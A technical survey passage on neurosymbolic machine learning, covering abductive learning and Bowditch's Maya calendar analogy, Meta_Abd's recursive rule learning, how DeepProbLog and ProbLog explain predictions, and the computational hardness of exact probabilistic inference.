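Even so, 4 of 10 runs failed. In some of these the network swapped two classes, taking queens for aces and aces for queens. In others it merged two classes, classifying both queens and kings as kings. In the six successful runs the network recognised every card. Averaged over those runs, the learned frequencies were very close to the true ones, at 0.203 for jacks (true value 0.2), 0.396 for queens (0.4), 0.155 for kings (0.15) and 0.246 for aces (0.25). The experimenters could easily tell the failed runs from the successful ones only because they knew which cards were in the images.

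## Abductive learning (2019), where logic corrects the network's labels

Unlike DeepProbLog, abductive learning (ABL) doesn't train its network through the probability of the label. An ABL system searches the network's output for symbols that are probably wrong, replaces them with symbols that fit the rules, and trains the network on the corrected output. It can also work out rules that are missing from the program. Dai and colleagues took the idea from how the scholar Charles Bowditch, in a 1910 book, deciphered a Maya calendar inscription.

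### Bowditch's Maya calendar

The inscription comes from Palenque, in southern Mexico. It begins with the mythical date of creation, gives a length of time, and ends with the date on which that time ran out. The scribes drew many of the numbers as heads of gods. Bowditch could identify only some of them by sight, but he knew how the calendar worked. Maya numerals count in twenties, except that a *tun* of 360 days contains 18 *winals* of 20 days.

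Dai and colleagues gave a longer account in 2018. Bowditch worked out that the first head, in the period, and the sixth, in the final date, stood for the same number. From experience with other Maya calendars he took the first for a 9, but the date he calculated disagreed with the inscription. He tried other numbers with similar-looking heads, recalculating until everything agreed. This gave a period of 1.18.5.4.0 and a final date of 1 Ahau 13 Mac. A 1 is very unusual in the first position, but later passages on the same tablet confirmed it.

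The check is easy to repeat. The period 1.18.5.4.0 stands for 1 × 144,000 + 18 × 7,200 + 5 × 360 + 4 × 20 + 0 = 275,480 days. The day number, written in front of "Ahau", runs from 1 to 13 and repeats, and creation fell on a day numbered 4. After 275,480 days the day number is 1, which matches the first position of the period, as it should. If the first position is 9 instead, the period is 1,427,480 days and the day number is 6, which doesn't match.

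### The learning problem

Bowditch largely knew the rules of the calendar. In the problem that Dai and colleagues set, some of the rules are missing as well. The training set D consists of pairs (x, y). In their main experiments, x is a row of images that make up an equation, and y is 1 if the equation is correct and 0 if it is not. A person supplies the background knowledge B. The system has to find a perception model p, which maps images to symbols, and a set of clauses Δ_C, which completes the definition of a correct equation. They should satisfy

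B ∪ Δ_C ∪ p(x) ⊨ y, for every (x, y) in D

where ⊨ means "entails". In DeepProbLog's addition task B already defines addition, so Δ_C would be empty.

Early in training most of the symbols are wrong, and usually no set of clauses fits all the labels. Dai and colleagues therefore maximise *consistency*, the size of the largest subset of the training set for which the entailment holds. Gradient descent can't do this directly. A small change in the network's weights either leaves every symbol unchanged or flips one, so consistency changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

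### One round of training

A round of training goes as follows.

1. The network classifies the symbols in a small sample of the training equations. Its outputs are *pseudo-labels*, symbols that serve as training targets although nobody has confirmed them.
2. The logic program looks for clauses Δ_C that derive the labels of these equations from B and the pseudo-labels.
3. If it finds none, a function δ marks some pseudo-labels as suspect, and the system replaces them with blanks.
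4. Abduction fills the blanks and proposes the missing clauses at the same time. B, the unmarked pseudo-labels, the new ones and Δ_C must together entail the labels.
5. The network trains on the revised pseudo-labels in the ordinary way, as though a person had written them down.

Choosing which symbols to mark is the hard part, because Prolog can detect that a set of symbols is inconsistent but not which symbol caused the inconsistency. Dai and colleagues use a *derivative-free* search method called RACOS, which needs only a score for each candidate. It tries several sets of positions and scores each by how many equations become consistent after abduction fills the blanks. It then trains a classifier to separate the better sets from the worse ones, and draws its next candidates from the region the classifier classifies as better. The search takes a lot of computation. *A Smooth Transition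 Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) attributes the inefficiency of earlier ABL methods to redundant calls to the knowledge base.

The function δ may mark at most M pseudo-labels. Without this limit, it could mark all of them, and abduction could always find some combination of symbols and clauses that fits the labels, whatever the images show. A small M keeps each revision close to the network's output, much as Bowditch tried only numbers whose heads looked similar. M was 2 in the 2018 experiments and 10 in the 2019 experiments.

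Checking consistency on the whole training set would take too long, so each round uses a subsample. In 2018 this contained only 5 to 10 equations, so the clauses from one round can be incomplete. Dai and colleagues give the example of a subsample containing only 1 + 10 = 11 and 11 + 100 = 111. A single rule, 1 + 0 = 1, accounts for both equations, because the procedure copies any digits left over in the longer number.

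The 2019 solution is to keep the clauses from many rounds, 50 sets in all. After training, the system checks every equation against each set and records the results as a row of zeros and ones. A small neural network then learns to predict the label from that row, which also helps with noise. The reason for a prediction therefore involves a network that weighs 50 sets of rules, none of which has to derive the answer by itself.

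### From [1,1,1,1,1] to [1,+,1,=,1]

In the equation task, the background knowledge describes what an equation looks like and how to calculate digit by digit. Its core, slightly shortened from the 2018 version, is

```
digit(0).
digit(1).
eq(X,Y,Z) --> digits(X), [+], digits(Y), [=], digits(Z).
calc(X,Y,Z) :- op_rules(R), bitwise_calc(R,X,Y,Z).
```

The arrow `-->` marks a grammar rule, so the third line defines an equation as some digits, a plus sign, more digits, an equals sign and a last group of digits. The predicate `bitwise_calc` works through X and Y from right to left and passes on any carry. It looks up each pair of digits in a list of rules R, but the program lacks this list. A rule such as `op(1,1,[1,0])` means that 1 and 1 make 10, or "write 0 and carry 1". The "+" sign may stand for an operation other than addition, such as xor, which gives 1 when two digits differ, or xnor,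 which gives 1 when they are the same.

Dai and colleagues follow one correct five-symbol equation through a round. The untrained network classifies all five images as 1, so the pseudo-labels are [1,1,1,1,1]. No operation rule can make these labels a valid equation, because an equation needs a plus and an equals sign. RACOS finds a δ that marks two positions, which gives [1,_,1,_,1]. Abduction fills the blanks to give [1,+,1,=,1], along with the rule `op(1,1,[1])`. The network then trains on the five images with the revised labels and begins to separate "+" and "=" from the digits.

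The new rule may be false, because the three remaining 1s are still guesses. The two signs are more certain. An equation of five symbols has exactly three digits, one for each number, so the grammar allows a plus sign only in second place and an equals sign only in fourth. The system can therefore identify both signs from the short equations before it has learned any arithmetic.

The clauses treat 0 and 1 alike, so nothing similar separates these two digits. Suppose the equations follow xor and the network swaps the digits, classifying every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The equation 1 + 0 = 1 then becomes 0 + 1 = 0, which is correct under xnor. If the system learns xnor, every label still follows. DeepProbLog's coin task has the same kind of ambiguity, since two networks could swap heads and tails, but here the learned rules change to match the wrong concepts. A person who read those rules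 would find the wrong operation, even though the predictions are correct.

### Equations with unknown rules

Dai and colleagues built equations from two sets of images. The Digital Binary Additive (DBA) set uses handwritten 0, 1, + and =. The Random Symbol Binary Additive (RBA) set keeps the same equation structure but replaces these symbols with characters picked at random from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. RBA is closer to Bowditch's problem, and swapping its "0" and "1" does no harm because the characters have no agreed meaning. The test equations use images that do not appear in training.

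The equations have between 5 and 26 symbols, with 300 training examples for each length, or 6,600 in total. One version of ABL used the full set, and another, ABL-short, used only the 1,200 equations with up to 8 symbols. There are 4! = 24 ways to match the network's four outputs to the four symbols and 4³ = 64 possible sets of operation rules, or 1,536 combinations. There are also 2^M ways to choose which pseudo-labels to revise, about a thousand for M = 10.

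The baselines were a bidirectional LSTM, a Transformer, and a Differentiable Neural Computer (a network with an external memory). All three processed the images with the same type of convolutional network as ABL, but had no background knowledge. Their accuracy fell quickly towards random guessing as the test equations grew longer. ABL remained much more accurate on both sets of images, and training on short equations alone made no significant difference. In the 2018 version, which also used training equations of 5 to 8 symbols, ABL's accuracy stayed above 80% for equations of up to 26 symbols. Dai and colleagues report that ABL learned the correct rules for the unknown operations.

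Some loss of accuracy on longer equations is unavoidable even with perfect rules. A network that recognises 99% of symbols gets all 26 symbols of the longest equations right only 77% of the time. All the methods also did worse on RBA than on DBA, though the rules have the same structure in both and the only difference is that RBA's images are harder to tell apart. Recognition seems to limit ABL more than reasoning does.

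Forty volunteers took a simplified version of the test, with five correct and five incorrect equations of 5 to 14 symbols. They received hints about how bitwise operations work but, like ABL, no specific rules. They scored about the same on DBA and RBA, and worse than ABL on both. The volunteers easily told the symbols apart, and Dai and colleagues conclude that machines are better at checking whether a theory is consistent, where people easily make mistakes. That may well be true, but ABL trained on at least 1,200 equations, so the result is weak evidence about whether it learns better than people.

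During training, the network's accuracy on individual symbols rose even though none of the symbols were labeled. On the RBA task, abduction also succeeded more often when the network was more accurate. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that recognition and rule learning help each other.

Two transfer experiments test the network and the rules separately. The first reused the network from the DBA task on xor equations written with the same characters, so only the rules were new. ABL reached about the same final accuracy as it did from scratch, but much faster. The second reused the rules learned on RBA for DBA, so only the images were new. Learning was again faster than from scratch, but slower than with an already trained network. Learning to recognise unlabelled symbols takes considerable work even when the rules are known.

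### What the reviewers objected to

The published NeurIPS reviews of the paper by Dai and colleagues were favourable, with reservations mostly about the experiments. Two of the three reviewers called the equation task "toy". One listed alternatives, such as counting ducks and geese in a picture or playing noughts and crosses from pixels, and asked whether the system could solve a version of the Maya inscription. NeurIPS accepted the paper despite what the meta-review called the "toy-ish nature of the experiments".

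Another objection was to the claim that ABL learns rules. Under the formal definition, ABL learns first-order clauses, but `op(1,1,[1,0])` is a ground fact, an entry with no variables in a small table of results. The general procedure for moving through the digits and handling the carry is in the background knowledge, and a person had to design it so that a table of facts would be enough to complete it. The reviewer who raised this objection also found the limit M ad hoc. A more generous reviewer had expected the supplied "bit-wise operations" to include AND and OR, and was impressed that they did not and that the system had learned xor itself.

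Both readings are fair. The system did discover the operation, but it chose from 64 candidates that its designers had made expressible.

After the reviews, Dai and colleagues added an experiment with chessboards. Each input is an image of a board between 2 × 2 and 10 × 10 squares, in which handwritten digits stand for the pieces: 6 for a castle, 8 for a bishop and 9 for a queen. A board is labelled valid if no piece attacks another, and invalid otherwise. The background knowledge contains the chess moves, and the network has to learn to recognise the pieces.

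| Method | Boards classified correctly |
|---|---|
| ABL with Prolog-based abduction | 97.6 ± 0.8% |
| ABL with Constraint Handling Rules | 97.9 ± 0.7% |
| ABL with CLP(FD), a constraint solver | 98.1 ± 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6 ± 1.6% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 51.3 ± 1.3% |

One reviewer raised the paper's score from 6 to 7 in response. The experiment shows that ABL works on a second problem and with three different reasoning systems. It doesn't address the objection about rules, because a person supplied all the rules.

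A reviewer also found the difference from DeepProbLog unclear. DeepProbLog weighs all the compatible assignments and sends a gradient through their total probability, so its reasoning must be differentiable. ABL selects one revised set of symbols, so it can use any program that performs abduction. In the earlier example of two images that sum to 1, DeepProbLog split its training signal 0.96 to 0.04 between the two possible readings, whereas ABL would train on only one of them, giving it full weight even if it was wrong. Gao and Jiang (2026) point out in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* that the feedback between network and logic can reinforce wrong concepts.

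### Meta_Abd and rules with variables

The 2019 paper suggested that a more powerful form of abduction could produce recursive clauses. Dai and Muggleton (2020) built such a system, Meta_Abd, at Imperial College London and described it in *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data*. It combines ABL with *inductive logic programming*, the learning of logic programs from examples.

Suppose three images show 1, 2 and 3, and the label is 6. Even if the network recognises every digit, the program could be a sum or a product. If the network takes the first image for a 2, a program that multiplies only the last two digits also gives 6. The system therefore has to choose the program H and the pseudo-labels z together. Meta_Abd scores each pair by

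score(H, z) = P(H | B) × P(z | x)

and considers only pairs from which the label follows. P(z | x) is the product of the network's probabilities for the chosen digits. P(H | B) equals 6/(π·c)², where c is the size of the program, so a program twice as large starts with a quarter of the probability. The network trains on the pseudo-labels from the best pair, and the cycle repeats.

Meta_Abd picks a candidate program first and uses it to narrow down the digits. For example, if the program is a cumulative sum and the label is 6, the digits must satisfy I₁ + I₂ = N and N + I₃ = 6. Only 28 of the 1,000 possible triples do. If the network is confident that the first two images show 2 and 3, the third has to be a 1. Dai and Muggleton found that this order takes far fewer inference steps than choosing the digits before looking for a program.

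The programs come from a *meta-interpreter*, a Prolog program that tries to prove each training example. For every goal it can use a known fact, abduce a constraint on the images, or create a new clause from a template. One template is P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B), where P, Q and R stand for predicates still to be chosen. Putting the predicate that is being defined in the place of R makes the clause recursive. With the supplied operations `add` and `eq`, two clauses are enough to define a cumulative sum:

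```
f(A,B) :- add(A,C), f(C,B).
f(A,B) :- eq(A,B).
```

Here `add` replaces the first two numbers in a list with their sum, and `eq` compares the last remaining number with the answer. Unlike a table of ground facts, these clauses contain variables and work for lists of any length. The interpreter abandons a proof as soon as its probability drops below that of the best proof so far.

Dai and Muggleton trained Meta_Abd on 3,000 lists of two to five handwritten digits, each labelled only with the sum of its digits, and tested it on lists of up to 100. The table gives the accuracy on single digits and the average error in the sum. NAC is a neural component designed for addition, and "ten labels" means the network first trained on one labelled image of each digit.

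| System | Single digits correct | Error, 5 digits | Error, 10 digits | Error, 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.80% | 15.30 | 44.31 | 449.83 |
| LSTM with NAC | 7.02% | 6.05 | 29.87 | 435.41 |
| LSTM with NAC, ten labels | 49.83% | 0.87 | 21.17 | 426.07 |
| Meta_Abd | 95.27% | 0.51 | 1.30 | 6.59 |
| Meta_Abd, ten labels | 98.11% | 0.26 | 0.68 | 4.71 |

A hundred random digits add up to about 450, so the neural baselines had learned almost nothing that carried over to long lists. DeepProbLog received the complete program for the sum but did not finish training within 72 hours, because recursion produces a huge number of ground facts. On products, DeepProbLog reached 93.64% on single digits, compared with 97.73% for Meta_Abd, but ran out of time in the test.

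The ten labels helped because Meta_Abd can get stuck on a wrong combination of program and digits. This happened more often with sums than with products, where fewer combinations fit a typical label. A product of 6 fits 9 triples of digits, while a sum of 6 fits 28. The labelled images raised the untrained network's accuracy to only 20–35%, but that was a good enough start.

In a second task, the system had to sort images of digits from largest to smallest. It could already list permutations using Prolog, but first had to learn what "sorted" means from fewer than 20 sorted examples. A network compared pairs of images, without any indication of whether it should learn "greater than" or "less than". Meta_Abd then reused both the learned definition and the network to find a sorting program, which tries permutations until one is sorted. Dai and Muggleton chose this very slow algorithm to make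 a fair comparison with NeuralSort, a differentiable sorting method.

| Completely correct orderings | 3 images | 5 images | 7 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta_Abd | 96.33% | 91.75% | 87.42% |
| NeuralSort, deterministic version | 95.49% | 88.26% | 80.51% |
| Neural Logical Machine | 17.97% | 1.03% | 0.01% |

Meta_Abd overcomes the objection about ground facts because it learns recursive clauses with variables. It only partly overcomes the objection about hand-crafted knowledge, since a person still supplies the arithmetic operations, the list operations and the templates. The templates are general, though, and adding more barely slows the search. The worst-case search took 1.57 seconds with nine templates and 1.52 with three. The tasks are still small puzzles with handwritten digits. More recent work has tried to learn rules from raw data by gradient descent instead. *Differentiable Rule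 Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) combines clustering with a differentiable rule learner to avoid a pre-trained network.

The sorting program also contains a helper predicate that Meta_Abd invented and named `s_1`. The clauses show how the program uses `s_1`, but a reader has to work out what it means.

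## What these systems can show a person as the reason for a prediction

DeepProbLog and ABL can show a person the digits and rules behind a predicted sum. In *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (Demers, 2025), De Raedt, one of DeepProbLog's creators, argues that this helps to explain the prediction. He considers symbolic methods explainable by nature, because if you prove something, "the proof is, in a sense, the explanation". When a neural network supplies the facts, he considers the proof only part of the explanation, because it doesn't let him look deep inside the network. He says a constraint imposed during training also gives users a reason to trust the model without a proof, because they know the model will satisfy it, but he calls this "not a full explanation" either.

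The idea of showing a person the rules behind a conclusion predates neural networks' current success. The early medical expert system MYCIN could report which rules had led to a diagnosis, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano recall in *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep learning.

The DeepProbLog papers claim less about explanation than the interview might suggest. The journal version begins by criticizing deep networks for giving no explanations, but it doesn't list explanation among DeepProbLog's own features. The features it lists are semantics, the integration of logic, probability and neural networks, and learning from examples. Manhaeve and colleagues also describe the digit network's output as a latent representation, because the training examples are labelled only with sums.

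*DeepProofLog* (2025) presents a related system that learns to generate proofs. One of its tasks is to predict missing facts in a knowledge graph, a collection of facts about named things. The paper calls the system's decisions "fully interpretable" because a proof expresses each classification. This is easier to accept for a knowledge graph than for images, since the facts in the graph are already symbols that a person can read. Even there, the system learns from data which proofs should get a high probability, and the proof doesn't show why it received that probability.

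In ABL, "explanation" usually has its technical meaning from abduction. Such an explanation serves mainly as training data for the network, and it may or may not also help a person understand the prediction.

### One proof, one world or the whole posterior

Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, expect a probabilistic system to have several competing explanations, so they want a way to compare explanations as well as a definition of explanation. They also distinguish explaining a belief from explaining an observation. In the addition task, a user who asks why the system predicts a sum of 1 wants to understand a belief. During training, the sum of 1 is an observation, and the question is which digits produced it.

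Take the earlier example, in which DeepProbLog gave a probability of 0.50 to the statement that images `a` and `b` add up to 1. With the network's outputs filled in, the program is

```
0.8::digit(a,0); 0.1::digit(a,1).
0.2::digit(b,0); 0.6::digit(b,1).
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,0), digit(b,1).
addition(a,b,1) :- digit(a,1), digit(b,0).
```

The simplest reason a system can show is a single proof: `a` is a 0, `b` is a 1, and 0 + 1 = 1. This proof has a probability of 0.48. Tools for finding the most probable proof are nearly as old as ProbLog. YAP-Prolog's *The Problog-I Language and Learning System* lists a command, `problog_max`, that returns the probability of the best explanation and the facts it used. *Probabilistic Inductive Querying Using ProbLog* describes this search as a form of probabilistic abduction, because it returns the most likely cause of the query's success.

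Version 2.2 of ProbLog also has an `explain` mode, which lists mutually exclusive proofs and adds up their probabilities. For the program above, it lists two proofs with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.02, which add up to 0.50.

Such a list is harder to interpret when the proofs can overlap. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) defines an explanation as a minimal set of probabilistic facts that entails the query. In its example, a direct edge connects c to d with probability 0.9, and a detour through e has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. These add up to 1.3, so they can't be shares of one prediction. The probability that at least one route exists is 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.94. One can split this into exclusive cases by giving the direct edge its full 0.9 and the detour the remaining 0.04, or by giving the detour its full 0.4 and the direct edge the remaining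 0.54. Both splits are correct, but they give very different impressions of how much the detour matters. Digit addition doesn't have this problem, because its alternatives never overlap.

A system could also show the most probable compatible assignment. ProbLog's `mpe` mode, short for "most probable explanation", finds the most probable world in which all queries and evidence hold. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* contributed general methods for this task when researchers mostly computed query probabilities without evidence. In the addition example, the most probable compatible assignment is 0 for `a` and 1 for `b`, the same digits as in the best proof.

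With more facts, a world and a proof can look quite different. The documentation of `mpe` uses a graph with seven uncertain edges, and the evidence is that node 1 can reach both node 5 and node 6. The answer is a world with four edges present and three absent, which has a probability of 0.029. Only three of the four edges lie on the routes to nodes 5 and 6. The fourth, from node 4 to node 5, is included only because its probability is 0.8, which makes it more likely to exist than not.

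The evidence has a probability of about 0.111. The full world accounts for 26% of that, and the three edges that make the evidence true account for 65%. A user who saw only the full world would get a longer and less probable answer than necessary. ProbLog's `map` mode avoids some of this unneeded detail by assigning values only to the facts the user asks about and summing over the rest.

The most complete explanation is the posterior over assignments, which gives every compatible assignment its share of the query probability. As in training, the shares are 0.96 for the digits 0 and 1, and 0.04 for 1 and 0. ProbLog's `explain` mode doesn't accept evidence, so a user has to manually divide each proof's probability by the total. ProbLog's *Builtins and Libraries* documents a predicate, `subquery`, that can return the probability of a goal given a list of evidence. With `addition(a,b,1)` as the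 evidence, the probability of `digit(a,0)` is 0.96.

The 0.96 is the probability that the digits are 0 and 1 if the sum is 1, and the system gives that sum a probability of only 0.50. Someone who saw only the 0.96 might take an uncertain prediction for a nearly certain one. A good display would include both numbers, and perhaps the closest alternatives, such as the 0.16 for two zeros.

The DeepProbLog package's README mentions no command for explanations, but a user can copy the network's outputs into a ProbLog program like the one above and apply ProbLog's own tools.

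### When one proof gives the wrong impression

In the example so far, one proof accounts for 96% of the query probability, so leaving out the other does little harm. Now suppose both images are hard to read, and the network gives each one a probability of 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being a 5.

| Image a | Image b | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.3025 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.2475 |
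| 5 | 3 | 8 | 0.2475 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.2025 |

DeepProbLog predicts 8, with a probability of 0.495, because it adds the probabilities of two readings of the images, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. No single proof can show this addition. If the system explains the prediction with only the proof "3 + 5 = 8", the explanation accounts for about half of the probability. It also suggests that the network recognised a 5 in image `b`, when the network gave 3 a higher probability than 5 in both images. The most probable reading is 3 and 3, which gives a sum of 6.

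A separate posterior for each image doesn't help much either. Given a sum of 8, each image is a 3 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.5. These figures don't show that the images can't both be a 3, so the user has to see the pairs of digits.

An ABL system with the same network would give a different answer. It would take the most probable symbol for each image, 3 and 3, and derive 6. Its explanation would be complete at the level of the logic, since the answer depends on a single assignment of symbols to the images. But the system ignores the uncertainty in the network's output, and in this case that changes the prediction.

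Listing the whole posterior is only practical for small problems. A single-digit sum has at most ten compatible assignments, but a sum of 99 from two two-digit numbers has 100. A system can instead show the few most probable assignments and their combined share, which here would be 50% for one pair and 100% for two. *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2015) uses similar arithmetic for a different purpose. One explanation gives a lower bound on the query probability, and combining several improves the bound. A single proof also matches the prediction more closely if the system uses fewer proofs, as in the approximate version of DeepProbLog by Manhaeve, Marra and De Raedt (2021), which searches for the best proof.

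### Labels that abduction revised and rules that a system learned

ABL produces something that DeepProbLog does not, a corrected set of symbols for each training example. ABLkit's *Reasoning part*, from the documentation of a Python toolkit for abductive learning, shows how this works for two images that the network has classified as 1 and 1 although their sum is 8. If only one of the symbols may change, the function `abduce_candidates` returns two pairs, 1 and 7 or 7 and 1. If both may change, the documented list grows to seven pairs. (It leaves out 0 and 8 in either order, which also add up to 8.)

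A second component, the reasoner, then picks one candidate, by default the one the network gives the highest probability. In the documentation's example, the network assigns a 99% probability to the first image showing a 1 and gives all ten digits the same probability for the second. The reasoner returns 1 and 7. The 7 comes entirely from the label and the first image, but a person who saw this result might think that the network had found a 7 in the second image.

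ABLkit stores these revised symbols with the training examples, so a developer can inspect them to find out what the network is learning from. They can't explain a prediction on a new input, because abduction starts from the label and a new input has none. According to ABLkit's description of the process, the system then runs only forward, from the network's symbols through the rules to an answer.

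Another class in ABLkit's source code returns both the best candidate and a weighted mixture of the candidates. The weights look like posterior probabilities but come from a different formula. For the two pairs that add up to 1, the default scaling would produce weights of about 0.996 and 0.004, instead of the posterior probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04.

A person can also read the rules a system has learned. These rules describe the system as a whole, and they are the only kind of explanation here that can reveal a mistaken general principle. The operation tables from the 2019 experiments and the recursive clauses from Meta_Abd are both short enough to read. In the equation experiments, however, each prediction drew on 50 sets of rules, so any one set gives only part of the reason.

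In ABLkit's standard set-up, the user supplies the knowledge base, so there are no learned rules to show. There may be no proof to show either. For digit addition, the knowledge base is a Python function that returns `sum(pseudo_labels)`. The user can see the digits and the result and can rerun the function, but the toolkit doesn't produce a chain of rules. The user can instead supply the same knowledge as a Prolog file, whose rules people can read one by one.

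### What the logic guarantees

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the calculation that produced the answer. The full list of weighted assignments in DeepProbLog is faithful at the level of the logic, because the query probability is the total of those weights. Anyone can check that the rules lead from a 0 and a 1 to a sum of 1.

The guarantee has the form "if the images show these digits and the rules are right, then the sum is 1". It doesn't cover how the network arrived at a probability of 0.6 that image `b` shows a 1. The network may have responded to the shape of the stroke, or to something in the image unrelated to the digit.

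The proof also doesn't establish that an output named "1" stands for the digit one. The programmer chooses the name, and training on final labels may attach it to something else, as happened in DeepProbLog's coin task. In a run where both networks had swapped heads and tails, two coins showing tails would lead to the proof "the first coin shows heads, the second coin shows heads, so they are the same". The proof is valid and its conclusion is true, but both of the facts it starts from are false.

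An expert can read the rules in these systems and object to them, which is an advantage over a network that has learned its own version of the rules. But a proof takes the rules as given, so a proof from a wrong rule looks as tidy as one from a correct rule.

Even the step from concepts to label can be inexact. ABLkit has a setting called `max_err` for tasks with numerical answers, where an exact match may be impossible. If a user sets it to 1 in the addition task, the toolkit accepts 1 and 6 as a candidate for a sum of 8, although they add up to 7. Researchers would still call this pair an explanation, even though the label does not follow from it.

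### Highlighted pixels and concept bottlenecks

*Attribution methods* explain a network's output by scoring how much each part of the input influenced it. For an image, the scores usually appear as highlighted pixels. Stan and colleagues argue that such methods often provide only shallow insight and may not satisfy a user who wants to understand the reasoning. The addition task supports their argument. If a plain network predicts 8, the highlights will probably cover the strokes of both digits, and the user still won't know whether the network read 3 and 5 or 2 and 6, or whether it identified separate digits at all.

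Attribution, however, addresses the stage that a proof leaves out. If DeepProbLog reports that image `b` shows a 1, attribution can show a user which pixels raised that output. The circuit already provides a similar score for concepts, because the derivatives used in training measure how strongly the query probability depends on each one. Combining the two methods would show a user which concepts mattered and where in the image each one came from. This would not establish that the concepts have the right meaning, though highlights in an odd place could be a useful warning.

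Logical rules can also be used to explain a prediction after a network has made it. Dreossi (2025), in *Bridging Deep Learning and Logic Programming for Explainability through ILP*, describes a project in which neural networks predict the number of lightning strikes in the Italian region of Friuli Venezia Giulia. A separate program, FastLAS, learns rules from the meteorological data to explain the forecasts. Such rules may be easy to read and may agree with the network most of the time. But the network did not use them, so a user can check only whether they agree with its predictions. In DeepProbLog and ABL, the rules help produce the answer.

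*Concept bottleneck models* are closer to these systems. They also have a network that recognises named concepts, and the answer depends only on those concepts, but a learned layer replaces the rules in the last step. For digit addition, this layer would have to learn from examples how much each digit contributes to the sum. For medical images, it might learn how strongly each visible sign counts towards a diagnosis.

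A learned layer is useful when nobody can write down the rules, and experts often can't say exactly how they combine several signs. But the user gets weights instead of a derivation. A weight shows that a concept pushed the answer in some direction, but the layer may have learned that weight from an accidental pattern in the training data. In DeepProbLog, training can't change the definition of addition.

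The bottleneck model tends to offer better evidence of what its concepts mean, because its usual form trains on examples in which people have labelled the concepts as well as the answer. DeepProbLog and ABL try to do without those labels, which saves work but removes the most direct evidence that the network's output "1" stands for the digit one. In both designs, a user who notices that the network has misread a digit can correct it and see how the answer changes, but neither design explains why the network recognised the concept.

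### How much testing there has been

People who defend these explanations mostly argue from how the systems work, and there is much less evidence about how the explanations affect the people who use them. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025, 123 of which describe hybrid designs that combine symbolic and neural parts. They found few studies with human subjects, and evaluation methods varied widely. For high-stakes uses, they recommend measuring faithfulness and also running user studies or using protocols designed for auditors.

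None of the nine experiments in DeepProbLog's journal paper involved a person working with a proof. In the original ABL experiments, the forty volunteers solved equations themselves but did not judge the system's explanations.

Accuracy on individual concepts is the nearest thing to a quantitative test of an explanation. ABLkit includes a metric for it, `SymbolAccuracy`, and a separate one for the results of reasoning. Checking whether the digits in an explanation match those in the images is necessary, but it requires correct concept labels, which these methods try to do without. It also doesn't measure whether the explanation helps anyone. An experimenter could test that by showing one group only the predicted sums and another group the sums, the digits and their probabilities, then counting how many wrong predictions each group catches.

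## The cost of exact reasoning and the approximations made since 2020

DeepProbLog computes a query's probability by summing the probabilities of all compatible assignments, whose number can grow much faster than the number of images. For example, if four images of digits form two two-digit numbers that add up to 63, the first number can be anything from 0 to 63 and determines the second, so 64 of the 10,000 possible readings fit the label. Valentin, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference*, point out that trying every reading of two N-digit numbers takes at least 10²ᴺ operations. Up to 10ᴺ of those readings can fit a single label. With four-digit numbers, 10,000 of the 100 million readings fit the label 9,999.

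People who add on paper avoid this problem by working from right to left. For a sum of 63, the last digits must add up to 3 (four pairs of digits) or to 13 (six pairs). If they make 3, there is nothing to carry and the first digits must add up to 6 (seven pairs). If they make 13, the carry is 1 and the first digits must add up to 5 (six pairs). That gives 4 × 7 + 6 × 6 = 64 pairs again, but the probability now has a much shorter formula:

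P(63) = P(last digits make 3) × P(first digits make 6) + P(last digits make 13) × P(first digits make 5)

This takes 25 multiplications, compared with 192 when every pair is listed. Each further column adds at most 20 pairs of digits, so two 15-digit numbers involve at most 300 pairs, even though a label can have 10¹⁵ compatible assignments.

The amount of computation exact reasoning needs therefore depends partly on how a person writes the rules. DeepProbLog's program for two-digit numbers builds both numbers in full before adding them, so grounding produces all 64 pairs. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) finds that exact circuits handle long additions efficiently when their variables follow the order of the carries.

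Manhaeve and colleagues report that grounding and compilation take about 0.01 seconds for an addition example and 1.3 seconds for a poker example. Reusing one circuit per label works well for the 19 sums of single digits, but less well for two four-digit numbers, which have 19,999 possible sums, while the 60,000 MNIST training images make only 7,500 examples. In the 2025 comparison by Valentin and colleagues, DeepProbLog's reasoning took 0.024 seconds per example for single digits and 0.48 seconds for two-digit numbers, and it exceeded the six-hour time limit on three-digit numbers.

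### What the hardness results cover

Computing a query probability is a case of *weighted model counting*. Given a logical formula and a weight for each possible value of each variable, the task is to multiply the weights within each assignment that satisfies the formula, then add up the products. This problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the formula.

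Training needs gradients, not probabilities, so one might hope for an easier problem. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that exact gradients are just as hard. If x is a yes-or-no fact with probability p, then

∂P(q)/∂p = P(q given x) − P(q given not x)

so each derivative is the difference between two query probabilities. Conversely, a suitable derivative yields any query probability.

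Approximate gradients would be good enough for training, but guaranteeing their accuracy is also hard. Maene and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to approximate gradients so that the relative error exceeds a chosen limit ε with at most a small probability δ. They use relative error because the true gradient may be tiny. A method that always returned zero would then have a small absolute error, but the network would learn nothing from it.

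Random sampling works poorly early in training because few samples match the label. In one example, the images show 1720 and 2196 and the label is their sum, 3916. If an untrained network gives every digit equal probability, a random reading of the eight images has the right sum about once in 25,000 draws, and the other draws contribute nothing to the gradient. In an experiment with four-digit numbers, sampled gradients were useless at first and became accurate after about 700 training steps, once the network was more confident.

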